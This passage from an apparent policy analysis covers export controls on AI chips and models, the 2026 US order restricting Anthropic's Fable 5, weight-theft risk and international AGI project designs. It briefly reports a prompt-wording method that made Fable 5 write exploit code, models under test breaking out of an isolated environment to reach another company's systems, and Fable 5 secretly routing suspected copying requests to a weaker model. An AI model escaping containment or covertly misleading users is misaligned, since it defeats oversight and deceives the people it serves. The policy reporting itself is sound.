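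Claims about individual Chinese models are even weaker evidence. Singh reports a social-media post in which Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and two other Chinese developers had built their latest models with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which China is not allowed to import. Even if he is right, the companies could have rented the chips abroad instead of smuggling them.

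By May 2026 Washington had approved the sale of almost twice as many chips to four Chinese companies as smugglers delivered in 2024, according to the median estimate. China accepted far fewer than Washington offered, but a single decision to grant licences could have allowed in more chips than a year of smuggling.

### Failures of coverage and failures of enforcement

An export control can fail because the rule does not cover a transaction or because nobody stops a transaction that the rule forbids. More customs inspectors would not have stopped lawful sales of Dutch machines, since no rule forbade them. Smuggling is already illegal, so a longer control list would not stop it.

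| What China obtained | Why the control failed | Who could have prevented it |
|---|---|---|
| Modified Nvidia chips, until October 2023 | Coverage: the US rules did not include them | The United States |
| Dutch and Japanese machines, until mid-2023 | Coverage: allied controls had not begun | The Netherlands and Japan |
| Help for advanced factories after 2023 | Coverage: narrower allied rules on services | The Netherlands and Japan |
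| Computing power rented abroad, until November 2026 | Coverage, or enforcement if BIS's reading is right | The United States |
| Nvidia chips smuggled through other countries | Enforcement | The United States and the transit countries |
| Processors made in Taiwan for Huawei | Enforcement | The manufacturer, Taiwan and the United States |
| H200 chips in 2026 | Neither: Washington allowed the sales | The United States |

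One of the largest known evasions involved Huawei. American rules had forbidden the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC from making advanced chips for Huawei since 2020. Researchers at CSIS estimated in 2025 that Huawei had still obtained more than two million pieces of silicon for its AI processors from TSMC, through companies that concealed the real customer. American law covered these sales, but officials in Washington could not see who was behind the orders.

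The United States failed at least as often as its allies did, and its failures mattered far more for chips. But even a perfect American policy would have left China free to buy chipmaking machines from ASML and Tokyo Electron.

Enforcement also depends on countries that make neither chips nor machines. In July 2025 Malaysia began requiring permits to move American AI chips through its territory, according to The Decoder's *Malaysia tightens grip on US AI chip shipments*. In November 2026 its trade minister said data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. A few days later the United States put Malaysia on its list of five high-risk countries. It has also threatened import restrictions and new licence requirements against countries that tolerate evasion. Licensing officials are supposed to consider how well each country's controls work, so Malaysia may still benefit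 from its efforts.

The American government could have done more on its own against one suspected smuggling route. US officials suspect Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, of helping to pass Nvidia chips to China. The Commerce Department needed no foreign government's approval to put the company on the Entity List, but had not done so by mid-November 2026. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, has faced criticism for that decision.

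### What China can make for itself

The controls have made AI processor production in China slow and expensive, but they have not stopped it. SMIC makes chips such as Huawei's Ascend 950 with deep ultraviolet machines, ASML's older type. Chinese factories have at least 340 of these machines, more than double the number at the end of 2023, according to one estimate in the Hindustan Times article.

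These machines have to print the finest patterns in several passes, and each pass adds a chance of error. People in the industry think only about 40 per cent of the chips work, compared with the usual 80 per cent, so SMIC would need about twice as many silicon wafers for the same output. David Dai, an analyst at the broker Bernstein, says Chinese chipmakers cannot shrink their designs any further with the machines they have.

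Chinese firms could buy older chipmaking machines in large numbers but still could not fully replace the extreme ultraviolet machines, which a single company made and a single government withheld. This is the best evidence that denying China those machines has worked.

Estimates of output are harder to trust. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, but he was in charge of the controls and had an interest in their appearing to work. A year later James reported that Chinese chips had taken over much of the domestic market before the H200s arrived. Their market share doesn't prove that they are as good as foreign ones, since Beijing was limiting the competition.

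China is also making more of its own machines. Local suppliers' share of Chinese spending on chipmaking equipment rose from less than a tenth in 2021 to more than a quarter in 2026, according to Bernstein. Some of this growth would have happened without the controls because China was already subsidising the industry. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine with the help of former ASML engineers. The prototype could generate the light but had not made working chips. The government's target for working chips was 2028, but people close to the project considered 2030 more realistic.

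If the later date is right, the Dutch ban that began in 2019 will have lasted about eleven years by the time China can replace the machine. Nobody can say how much sooner China would have tried to replace it if ASML had been free to sell.

### Acting first or agreeing first

People who favour acting first can cite the controls on chips. If the United States had waited eleven months for the Netherlands, Chinese companies could have bought Nvidia's best processors in that time, as well as foreign machines. Waiting for the Wassenaar Arrangement would have been worse, since Russia can block its decisions. The American rules also gave the allies a definite policy to respond to, and two of them acted within a year.

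In December 2024 the United States extended its export controls to chipmaking equipment and advanced memory made in South Korea, but left open an exemption if Seoul adopted equivalent controls. South Korea then had less reason to refuse, because its companies would have lost the business anyway.

The argument for agreeing first is based on what happened with the machines. For nine to eleven months, American toolmakers lost sales while foreign competitors kept theirs, and Chinese companies learned from the March 2023 announcement roughly how long they had left to buy. If the three governments had agreed in private and started on the same day, Chinese companies would have had little time to stockpile. But secrecy would have been difficult, since each government had to write rules and talk to its own companies.

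A supplier with competitors gains little by refusing alone. BIS therefore considers licence applications case by case, instead of presuming refusal, when a foreign-made machine can do the same job and no American rule covers that machine.

The two arguments can both be right because they concern different goods. The United States had good reason to restrict chips at once, since its own companies designed them and it claimed authority over the factories that made them. It had more to gain from an agreement on machines, even a late one. Because one rule covered both, the chip controls started promptly, but Chinese machine buyers had warning before the main foreign suppliers were ready to restrict sales.

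A third group thinks wider controls would hurt the countries that impose them. The Hindustan Times article argues that sales to China help pay for the research that keeps Western toolmakers ahead. China provided 19 per cent of ASML's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and a larger share of that of Tokyo Electron and Applied Materials, an American toolmaker. China also makes about two-thirds of the world's 28-nanometre chips, which go into cars and consumer electronics, so a ban on older machines could leave Western manufacturers short of parts.

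Ending ASML's repairs in China could help China learn how the machines work. A Chinese lithography company might take over the servicing, hire ASML's local staff and take the equipment apart. But Chinese engineers could already examine the machines, and a factory that lets someone dismantle a working machine loses that machine's output.

The commercial harm is less certain for AI chips. The bank Jefferies forecast that the November 2026 rule might cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion the following year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Nvidia replied that its total revenue would not suffer because it had so many unfilled orders. Both could be right if Nvidia lost those sales but sold the chips to other customers. A toolmaker with spare capacity would find its Chinese customers harder to replace.

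### Bills to force alignment, and Pax Silica

Congress is considering legislation to end the differences between American and allied controls. On 12 November 2026 the Republican chairmen of three House committees asked for four bills to be included in the annual defence act, according to National Herald's *US tightens AI chip curbs to block China's remote access*. The Chip Security Act would require advanced chips to include location verification, and the AI Overwatch Act would let Congress block chip sales to rivals. The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS clearer authority over rented computing power. These three bills mainly concern technology under American control.

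The fourth, the MATCH Act, would affect allies most. It would give them 150 days to adopt comparable controls, with a possible 90-day extension. Zhang (2026), in *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools*, explains that the restrictions on foreign toolmakers would cover repairs and software updates at designated Chinese factories, which would close the servicing gap that Wolf described in 2023.

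On 30 November Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Netherlands in opposing the bill at a meeting of EU trade ministers, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), citing Politico. Germany has its own interest, because two of ASML's main suppliers, Zeiss and Trumpf, are German. Maros Sefcovic, the EU trade commissioner, said that "controls between allies must be agreed, not imposed" and that Europe's existing controls had no leakage.

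The American sponsors of the MATCH Act object mainly to sales that European law allows, so Sefcovic's claim about leakage, even if true, does not resolve their complaint. The two sides disagree about what to withhold, and better enforcement of the present rules would not settle that disagreement.

In early December Congress had yet to decide whether to include the MATCH Act in the defence bill, which almost always passes. If Congress includes it, Washington will probably have the legal means to restrict ASML, since the company's machines contain American technology. Making the Dutch government cooperate would be harder. European governments successfully resisted similar American orders in the pipeline dispute of 1982. But ASML depends more on American parts and customers than most of the companies in that dispute did, so it would have more to lose by resisting.

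Pax Silica, which the United States launched in December 2025, relies on persuasion. Its November 2026 declaration covers smuggling and theft, on which the signatories' interests are fairly close, but provides no way to settle disagreements such as whether ASML should repair chipmaking machines in China. It could help officials identify the real buyer of a shipment of chips, a problem that American law has not solved in Taiwan or Singapore.

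## Access to the most capable AI models in 2026

The United States could withhold an American AI model simply by sending an order to its developer, as the Commerce Department did to Anthropic in June 2026. By contrast, it needed the Dutch government's help to keep the best chipmaking machines from China.

### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and repairing software flaws.

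Anthropic received the government's letter at 5:21 p.m. Washington time that Friday. From then on it needed a licence before any foreign national, including its own employees, could use either model, inside or outside the United States. Mondaq reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply. It had no reliable way to check its users' nationality that quickly, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

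The government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers. They had found a way to word requests so that Fable 5 would identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then ran the same requests on other models. Several less capable models found the same flaws, and every model it tested, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could write the same code. If these tests are right, China already had the ability that prompted the order.

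Anthropic had an interest in that conclusion, and officials may have worried more about what else the method could unlock than about these particular flaws. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). The government did not publish that evaluation at the time. Duncan (2026) reported in the Washington Post that six days after the order, the government had still given no official explanation.

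### An uncertain legal basis

Commerce cited two legal provisions, which Mondaq describes. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence for particular exports because they might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. BIS had never before used these provisions to cover every foreigner.

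It is also unclear whether letting foreign customers use a model counts as exporting it. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS advised companies that letting a foreign customer use software remotely was not an export as long as no technology or source code was transferred. A user of Fable 5 sends a prompt and gets an answer, but never sees the weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* therefore considers it "a considerable stretch" to call this a release of the technology.

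The government could reply that a rival can copy a model by asking it enough questions and training another model on the answers, a method known as distillation. This argument is doubtful, according to the essay, because under the same regulations, showing a foreigner in the United States a program's compiled code is not an export, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Still, the government's case looks stronger against a laboratory that sends millions of prompts than against an ordinary customer.

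Legion, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its powers. The controls ended a week later, which may leave the courts with less reason to rule on that claim.

The order also bypassed much of the American government. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but Kessler said that BIS did not need their formal approval for a letter of this kind. The procedure let one department act without most of the bodies that may be able to block a decision within a single state.

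### The return of Fable 5 and the limits on Mythos

On 26 June the Commerce Department sent a second letter exempting a list of "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. More than 100 companies and institutions regained access to the model, according to The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026). Fable 5 remained unavailable.

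Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. 9to5Mac reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in the models, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity. Anthropic had also trained a new filter that blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99 per cent of the time but blocks harmless programming requests more often.

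The government also influenced a release without issuing an order. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first. Under an executive order of 2 June, developers may show the government a new model up to 30 days before release. This is officially voluntary, but Kessler told the House committee that BIS had "tools at our disposal" if companies did not follow the procedure.

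Anthropic still restricts access to Mythos. On 30 November 2026 it offered a newer version, Mythos 5.2, to American public-sector security teams whose identity it has verified, according to its *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden vulnerabilities* (2026). Elsewhere it has largely limited access to banks, big technology companies and cloud providers. Because the licence requirement ended in June, these limits now appear to depend on which customers Anthropic chooses and on its understandings with the government.

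### Complete, brief and indiscriminate

The order ended all lawful use of Fable 5 by rivals within hours. No chip control has cut off rivals' lawful supply so quickly and completely. Only one company had to comply, because it could turn off the model for every customer at once. But Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, and a rival could have collected and kept its answers during that time.

The ban on Fable 5 lasted 19 days. The Commerce Department ended it by agreement with the company, and no foreign government had the power to prolong it. The limits on Mythos have lasted much longer, with the developer's cooperation.

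Losing Fable 5 probably delayed China little, if at all. Chinese laboratories lost less than three weeks of access to a model whose safeguards already blocked most cyberattack work, and they had models of their own. Withholding Mythos may have mattered more, because the best closed models did much better than Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July's tests of software exploits.

The order's effect on substitution is harder to judge. Lawfare describes three announcements made within days of the order. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model based on Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba. Sakana, a Japanese laboratory, advertised a system "without the risk of export controls". Training a leading model takes longer than a few days, so the order can have affected little more than the timing and marketing of these releases, although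 Lawfare calls all three deliberate responses.

National Law Review reports that by mid-2026 Chinese models handled about 61 per cent of the text passing through OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many models. Without a figure from just before the order, this share doesn't show that the order drove customers away. CEPA argues that the order made European and Asian customers look for less erratic suppliers. If so, it encouraged substitution mainly among America's friends, since China was already developing its own models.

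Because the order was not applied selectively, Americans also lost a product that their government had not meant to deny them. Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect data on citizenship and nationality, so it might be able to apply a future order more selectively. A determined rival could still get access through a middleman of a permitted nationality.

### What the allies lost

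Before the order, Anthropic had let 200 institutions in 15 countries use Mythos Preview, an earlier version, to look for software weaknesses, according to Al Jazeera's *US export ban on Anthropic’s AI models further strains alliances* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute had also helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before its release. The letter of 12 June made no exemption for either kind of cooperation.

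At the G7 summit that month, President Macron raised the matter at a lunch with President Trump and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI. He warned that if the United States "from one day to the next can turn off ...", this would harm American AI companies as well as the economies that relied on them. The French AI and Digital Council, an official advisory body, had already responded on 15 June. Its *Dependence Day?* (2026) treats the order as a step towards making such cut-offs normal and calls for more European digital autonomy.

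Politicians and other prominent figures in Britain, Canada and the Netherlands called access to leading models "critical infrastructure", according to Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models*. Many avoided criticising Washington directly. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* describes allied governments' reactions as mixed, but reports that within a week more than 100 senior American and allied security experts signed an open letter asking for the controls to end. *Emergency Pod* (Schneider, 2026) included the sharper complaint that Canadians could not use the models while loopholes still let the chips used to make them go to China.

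The end of the export controls did not restore equal treatment. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reports that in early July the administration was still keeping allies from the most powerful models and criticising Europe for lacking a strong AI industry. The June order had shut out Australian security agencies, among others. In November Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, said that the United States had been wrong to withhold Mythos from its closest intelligence partners and that Australia should have priority access, according to Head Topics' *US Lawmaker Lori Trahan Urges Priority AI Access for Australia*.

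Some allied institutions have since gained access through companies. In November OpenAI said it was working with NATO's communications agency to give the alliance's core institutions advanced models for defending their networks. Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI gives NATO access to advanced cyber defense models* adds that the company already had partnerships with the EU's cybersecurity agency and with national agencies in France, Germany and Poland. These partnerships help defenders, but a company's promise cannot protect them from another letter like the one Anthropic received.

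The Pax Silica declaration of the same month does not appear to fill this gap. *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (News, 2026) describes the declaration's terms and mentions no guarantee of access to models.

Woodward and Rogoyski compare the allies' position with their earlier dependence on GPS, the American satellite navigation system. For years the United States deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate. Even after it stopped in 2000, it could still deny the service in a crisis. That possibility was enough to make Europe build Galileo, while Russia revived its own system and China built one. Woodward and Rogoyski think American assurances are even less credible for AI, because private companies own the models and answer to their shareholders as well as their government.

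Most allies would find an AI model harder to replace than GPS, because a navigation system stays useful for decades, while an AI developer has to keep paying for larger training runs to keep up with competitors. Stanford University's AI Index counts 59 notable models from American organisations in 2025, 35 from Chinese ones and no more than eight from any other country. Many national projects build on another developer's model. The United Arab Emirates built its K2 Think on Qwen, and Singapore moved its main national model to a Qwen base.

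Chinese models also carry political risk. Beijing could stop its companies from publishing future weights, perhaps after somebody used a Chinese model to attack Chinese interests. It could not take back copies that foreigners had already downloaded, but those would gradually fall behind newer models.

### How far behind the Chinese models are

Two government bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), have published some of the most useful comparisons. National Law Review reports CAISI's general estimates and the coding result below, and Woodward and Rogoyski describe the joint security tests.

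| Who measured, in 2026 | Chinese open-weight model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About eight months behind the leading models |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Comparable overall to Claude Opus 4.6, an American model released about six months earlier |
| A coding leaderboard, July | Kimi K3 | Ahead of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 |
| AISI and CAISI, July | Kimi K3 | Completed a simulated network attack once in ten attempts, against six or seven times for the strongest closed models |

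The estimates of eight months and six months are for different Chinese models, so the drop does not prove that the gap is closing. Both estimates also describe the middle of 2026, and the gap may have changed since then as developers in both countries kept working.

Much of the disagreement comes from what each test measures. The simulated attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached step 28 or 29. On long tasks, a small difference in reliability at each step produces a large difference in results. A model with a 93 per cent chance of completing each step would finish all 32 about one time in ten, while a model with a 98.7 per cent chance would finish about two times in three. Two models could therefore score nearly the same on a coding test made up of short tasks even if one was much better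 at running a whole attack.

It also matters whether the American models are tested with their safeguards on. AISI and CAISI tested closed models without them, which suits a government worried that the weights will be stolen, since a thief could try to remove the safeguards. Such tests are less informative about an ordinary attacker, who can buy Fable 5 only with its safeguards on. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks, so it may be more useful than Fable 5 for some hostile uses, even though it is the weaker model.

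Public comparisons can also understate the American lead, because they leave out models that laboratories have built but not released. Comparisons based on a single test are uncertain too. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent on the 41 software-exploit tasks, compared with 24 per cent for the best earlier open-weight model. AISI and CAISI based their overall rating of Kimi K3's cyber abilities on those tasks alone and warned of a wide margin of error.

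### Why weights are harder to guard than chips

A smuggler has to move thousands of chips past customs to supply a large training run, but a thief can copy a finished model over a network. At one byte per parameter, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would take up 2.8 terabytes, which an ordinary one-gigabit-per-second connection could transfer in a little over six hours. Limiting the connection to a hundredth of that speed would make the theft take 26 days and give the defenders more time to notice.

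The thief would also need chips to run the model, but far fewer than to train it. About two dozen H200s have enough memory to hold a file of that size. Chip controls can limit how many people use a stolen model at once, but can hardly stop a government from running it at all.

Legal controls on exporting model weights do little to stop someone willing to steal them, and the chip rule of November 2026 removed the American control. The main protection is the laboratory's own security. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* describes five levels of security defined by RAND, an American research organisation. The lowest keeps out amateur hackers, and the highest would have to withstand the best state intelligence services, whose operations can involve a thousand or more people. Such a service might attack the network while recruiting employees, tampering with equipment before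 delivery and measuring a building's electromagnetic emissions for clues about the model inside.

In 2025 Sella Nevo, lead author on RAND's study, said there was no reliable way to guarantee that nobody could extract the weights of an AI system connected to the internet. A laboratory could keep the model in a sealed building, but then customers could not use it. Nevo also said that most employees do not need to read the full weights, so the strictest rules could apply to a small group.

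A later incident also gives reason for doubt. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models in an environment it believed was isolated, but the models found a previously unknown flaw and reached the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI, one of the leading developers, had misjudged how well its own system was closed. The incident was not a theft of weights, but a thief inside a laboratory would also need a way to get the weights out.

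A rival can also copy part of a model's ability without breaking in, through distillation, which means training another model on its outputs. OpenAI has suggested that DeepSeek distilled an OpenAI model to build R1, and Anthropic has accused foreign laboratories of systematically querying its models. Distillation imitates a model without recovering its weights, but researchers have reconstructed pieces of one OpenAI model just by sending it queries.

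Developers can look for customers who seem to be collecting answers to copy a model. When Fable 5 detected such requests, it passed them to a weaker model without telling the user. AI researchers complained that this was deceptive and hampered legitimate work, so Anthropic made the switch visible on 11 June, according to the Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power*. The change was fairer to honest users, but it also lets copiers see which requests to reword.

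Each new customer helps pay for the next model but also gives rivals another possible way to query the current one and copy it. This applies to both companies and governments. Restricting Mythos to a few vetted organisations reduces the risk of copying but leaves many defenders without it.

### What a multilateral body might have done

No multilateral body had authority over Fable 5 in June, so how one would have acted can only be inferred. Much would have depended on which decision required members to agree. If it was the shutdown, they would probably have been too slow, since CoCom allowed 18 days for an ordinary decision on a single sale and the whole shutdown of Fable 5 lasted 19. If it was the release, the model might not have gone on sale on 9 June.

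Some of that slowness might have been useful. Testers from several governments could have checked the Amazon report and compared Fable 5 with other models, as Anthropic did afterwards. If they had reached the same result, the members might have asked for a better filter and left the model running. But if the weakness had been as serious as Washington feared, attackers could have used it while the governments deliberated.

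Members would almost certainly have tried to protect their own citizens' access. But Anthropic would have found it as hard to tell Canadians from Russians that evening as it did to tell Americans from foreigners. Unless the body had already required nationality checks, an urgent ban on outsiders would have shut the model down for members too.

A multilateral body could avoid some of these problems by letting one member suspend access immediately and requiring the others to confirm the decision within a few days. Allies would then have had a say in how long the shutdown lasted, and perhaps less reason to look for Chinese substitutes. The body could also leave the model's weights where they were, so that sharing the decision would not create another copy to steal. But it would still have needed the US government to make Anthropic obey, and the government could have ignored a vote to restore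 access.

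## Proposed international AI projects and how they would keep rivals out

No group of governments has yet built a frontier model together, so the proposals for doing so rest on reasoning rather than experience. Analysts can still assess whether the proposed rules would work as intended and compare them with the rules of earlier joint programmes.

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes four kinds of international body, two of which would handle advanced models directly. A "Frontier AI Collaborative" would develop or buy such models and give its members access to them. An "AI Safety Project" would bring researchers together to study how to make models reliable and harder to misuse.

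The Collaborative and the Safety Project would both have trouble limiting the spread of the technology. Ho and colleagues warn that the Collaborative may find it difficult to share the benefits of powerful models without spreading dangerous ones, because the same model can be both beneficial and dangerous. In the Safety Project, researchers with access to a model might copy its weights, use its answers to build an imitation, or learn enough about its design and training to rebuild it.

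The proposed remedies are to restrict membership, limit the movement of model weights and divide information so that few people see all of it. Researchers who test a model's behavior need only remote access. Those who study its inner workings need the weights, but they may be able to use older models. The Collaborative could also exclude states that are likely to use AI for non-peaceful purposes.

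Ho and colleagues leave open whether these measures would be enough. Their paper is evidence that a joint laboratory would have a problem with leaks, but it doesn't compare joint and national laboratories, so it doesn't show that a single state would have a smaller problem. Each restriction on access also makes membership less attractive, because access is the main reason for a government to join.

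### Belfield's allied partnership

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a partnership in which the US government, its allies and leading Western companies would train frontier models together. He ranks this partnership against a project run by one state and against private projects.

He ranks the national project first for security, the allied partnership second and private companies last. A state can impose strict checks on staff, buildings and computers. In 2024 he wrote that companies were not yet secure enough to stop criminal gangs or disloyal employees, let alone foreign intelligence services. Including allies might make espionage or sabotage easier, a concern he calls legitimate and serious. His ranking does not show how much less secure the allied partnership would be than the national project.

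Belfield thinks the partnership's other advantages could outweigh this loss. He ranks it first for legitimacy, safety, avoiding a race, keeping the peace and preventing misuse, but last for feasibility. Partners could share costs that might reach hundreds of billions of dollars. They could also contribute Dutch chipmaking machines, Taiwanese processors, British and Canadian researchers, and cheap electricity from Canada, France and Scandinavia. Together they would have a larger lead over China, and so more time for security and testing.

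Most of the partnership's security would come from American control. The data centres would be in the United States, and American security agencies would guard them. Belfield expects Washington to consult its allies but make the decisions itself, because a vote could end in deadlock or go against the United States. He compares the arrangement to the F-35 programme. Because the partnership would be a coalition led by one state, his ranking, even if right, does not show how secure a body with shared decisions would be.

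Security would also depend on how the partners used the finished model. Belfield suggests that the partnership could either keep the weights and give everyone remote access, or send the weights to a licensed company or agency in each country. He compares the second method to shipping uranium fuel from a central plant to power stations under inspection. But inspectors can detect missing uranium by weighing it, and no similar check would work for weights because copying a file leaves the original in place. Each licensed copy would also add another organization that has to protect the weights. Belfield gives the partnership a single security rank that doesn't distinguish between the two methods.

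Vetting staff would also be difficult. Belfield notes that many American government facilities employ only citizens, and that some require employees to have been born in the country. A joint project could hardly do the same. It would have to trust its partners to vet their own people, as the US Army trusted Britain's assurance about Klaus Fuchs, who turned out to be a Soviet spy.

The partnership would try to keep rivals from building an equivalent model by having manufacturers sell the best chips to it first, and perhaps to nobody else. Belfield also discusses chips that would start a large training run only after every partner had approved it with a digital signature. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that his plan and other international proposals depend on technical mechanisms of this kind, which do not yet exist in a form reliable enough for governments to use.

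### Forethought's nine founders

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a project that would give the allies more formal power. It uses AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean AI that can do essentially every economically useful task more cheaply than people can. The author calls the design a work in progress and expects many of its details to be wrong.

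The project would have nine founding members. Five belong to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The others are the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which supply essential parts of the chip industry. Taiwan, which makes most advanced processors, would not be a founder, because its absence might make China more willing to join. It could join later.

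One or more companies would develop AGI under contract. Members would need the project's permission for any outside training run that used more than 10²⁷ floating-point operations (FLOP), a count of the arithmetic steps in the run. Countries that accepted this limit without joining would receive cheap remote access to some models, a share of the profits and a promise that nobody would use the project's AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that refused would lose AI-related trade. The design therefore gives rivals a reason to accept the limit, as well as denying technology to those that refuse.

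Each government's votes would depend on how much of the project it owns. The United States would own 52 per cent, and the other eight founders would share 15 per cent. Another 10 per cent would go to countries that kept to the training limit. Other governments and companies could buy the remaining 23 per cent, but companies would not get votes.

The United States could make ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model's weights, would require two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders (six of nine). The United States could block any major decision but would need the consent of at least five other founders to pass one.

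Forethought's draft treaty mentions the two-thirds vote to release the weights but not the founders' consent, so the United States might be able to release them without any ally's agreement. If companies bought the whole 23 per cent and only shares with voting rights counted, the United States would have 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5 per cent, just over two-thirds.

Weights stay locked unless a large majority decides otherwise, but membership is open by default. The draft treaty invites all countries to join, including China, and makes it a major decision to exclude an applicant that is willing to invest and follow the rules. If that decision also needed the support of six founders, any four could block China's exclusion, and some founders have companies with large sales in China. As a member, China could buy the frontier chips that export controls are meant to deny it. In return, it would have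 to accept oversight of its largest training runs.

Half of the project's computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. The leaders of every founding member would have access to switches that could shut down the data centres. This arrangement is meant to stop the United States from seizing the project once it had built AGI, but it would also mean more sites to guard. Belfield expects spreading the computing over several countries to weaken security. He also cites an experiment in which a small model took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long to train this way. If any one founder could operate the switches alone, a rival could try to reach them through the founder with the weakest security.

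Forethought concedes that information security could be harder with more actors than in a purely American project. One critic of the Intelsat model, on which the design is based, argues that it may be impossible to stop a multilateral project from spreading its technology, and that this alone could be enough to reject the idea.

Supporters reply that the project could limit its membership and require strong security from its members and contractors. It could also share less than Intelsat, which gave members its technical data. Members would have less reason to develop their own frontier models, so there would be fewer national models that could be published or stolen. These measures could plausibly reduce leaks, but nobody has shown that they would make a joint project as secure as a national one.

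### What dividing the weights would protect

As one safeguard, Forethought proposes encrypting the weights and dividing them among the nine founders, if technically feasible, so that six founders would have to cooperate to unlock them.

Cryptographers have a standard way to divide the key to an encrypted file among the founders so that any six can recover it together, but no smaller group can. It uses a type of curve that six points determine completely, just as two points determine a straight line. The key is the point where the curve crosses the vertical axis, and each founder holds a different point on the curve. Five founders can't work out the key because their points give no information about where the curve crosses the axis.

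Suppose each founder has a 5 per cent chance each year of losing its share to a rival, the same risk as for the custodians in the earlier calculation. Over three years this comes to 14.3 per cent. If the losses are independent, the probability that a rival gets exactly k of the nine shares is

P(k) = C(9, k) × 0.143ᵏ × 0.857⁹⁻ᵏ,

where C(9, k) is the number of ways to choose k founders from nine. Adding the results for six, seven, eight and nine shares gives about 0.05 per cent, or one chance in 2,000.

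| How the members store the model | Chance that a rival gets all of it within three years |
|---|---:|
| One complete copy | 14% |
| Nine complete copies | 75% |
| Nine shares, of which six are needed | 0.05% |

*Illustrative figures, assuming a 5 per cent annual risk for each custodian and independent losses.*

On these assumptions, nine governments could guard a stored file far better than one government with a complete copy. But a single government could also divide a key among nine of its own agencies or sites, so the advantage comes from dividing the key, not from having more governments.

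The result also depends heavily on the assumption that each share is exposed independently of the others. The founders would probably use the same encryption software, and a flaw in it could expose all nine shares. If the chance of that were 1 per cent, that risk alone would be about twenty times the figure in the table.

Forethought intends the division mainly to protect against the United States, which would need five partners to unlock the weights. But six of the other eight founders could unlock them without the United States, even though it could veto the weights' release in a vote. Any four founders could also lock everyone out by refusing to cooperate.

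None of this protects a model while it is running. A computer answers a question by doing calculations with the weights, so an ordinary data centre needs them in usable form. Once six founders have unlocked the file, anyone who controls the machines can try to copy it. The risk then depends on how many places run the model. If nine data centres each run a complete copy and each has a 5 per cent annual risk of losing it, the chance of a loss within three years is back to 75 per cent. Training creates the same problem, because the weights are on the training machines before anyone can divide them.

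Researchers have looked for ways to divide a model even while it is in use. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) describes two. In secure multi-party computation, several parties each hold part of every weight and calculate together without revealing their parts. A weight of 7, for example, could be split into 12 for one party and −5 for another. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with numbers that remain encrypted. *Secure Multiparty Generative AI* (2024) proposes spreading a model over several servers, whose owners could not reconstruct all of it as long as at least one of them stayed honest. These methods require extra computing or communication, which is a serious drawback for models that already need large data centres.

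A simpler approach is to give each party some of the weights. *Scaling shared model governance via model splitting* (Martic, Leike and colleagues, 2018) measured how much more training someone would need to restore a model's performance if they had part of the trained model and all the training data, or the simulated environment in which it had learned. The missing part was harder to replace in models that had learned to play games than in models that recognised images. The difficulty also depended more on which part was missing than on how many weights it contained. A founder with a ninth of the weights might therefore hold a part that is essential or one that a thief could easily replace. The models tested were much smaller than today's.

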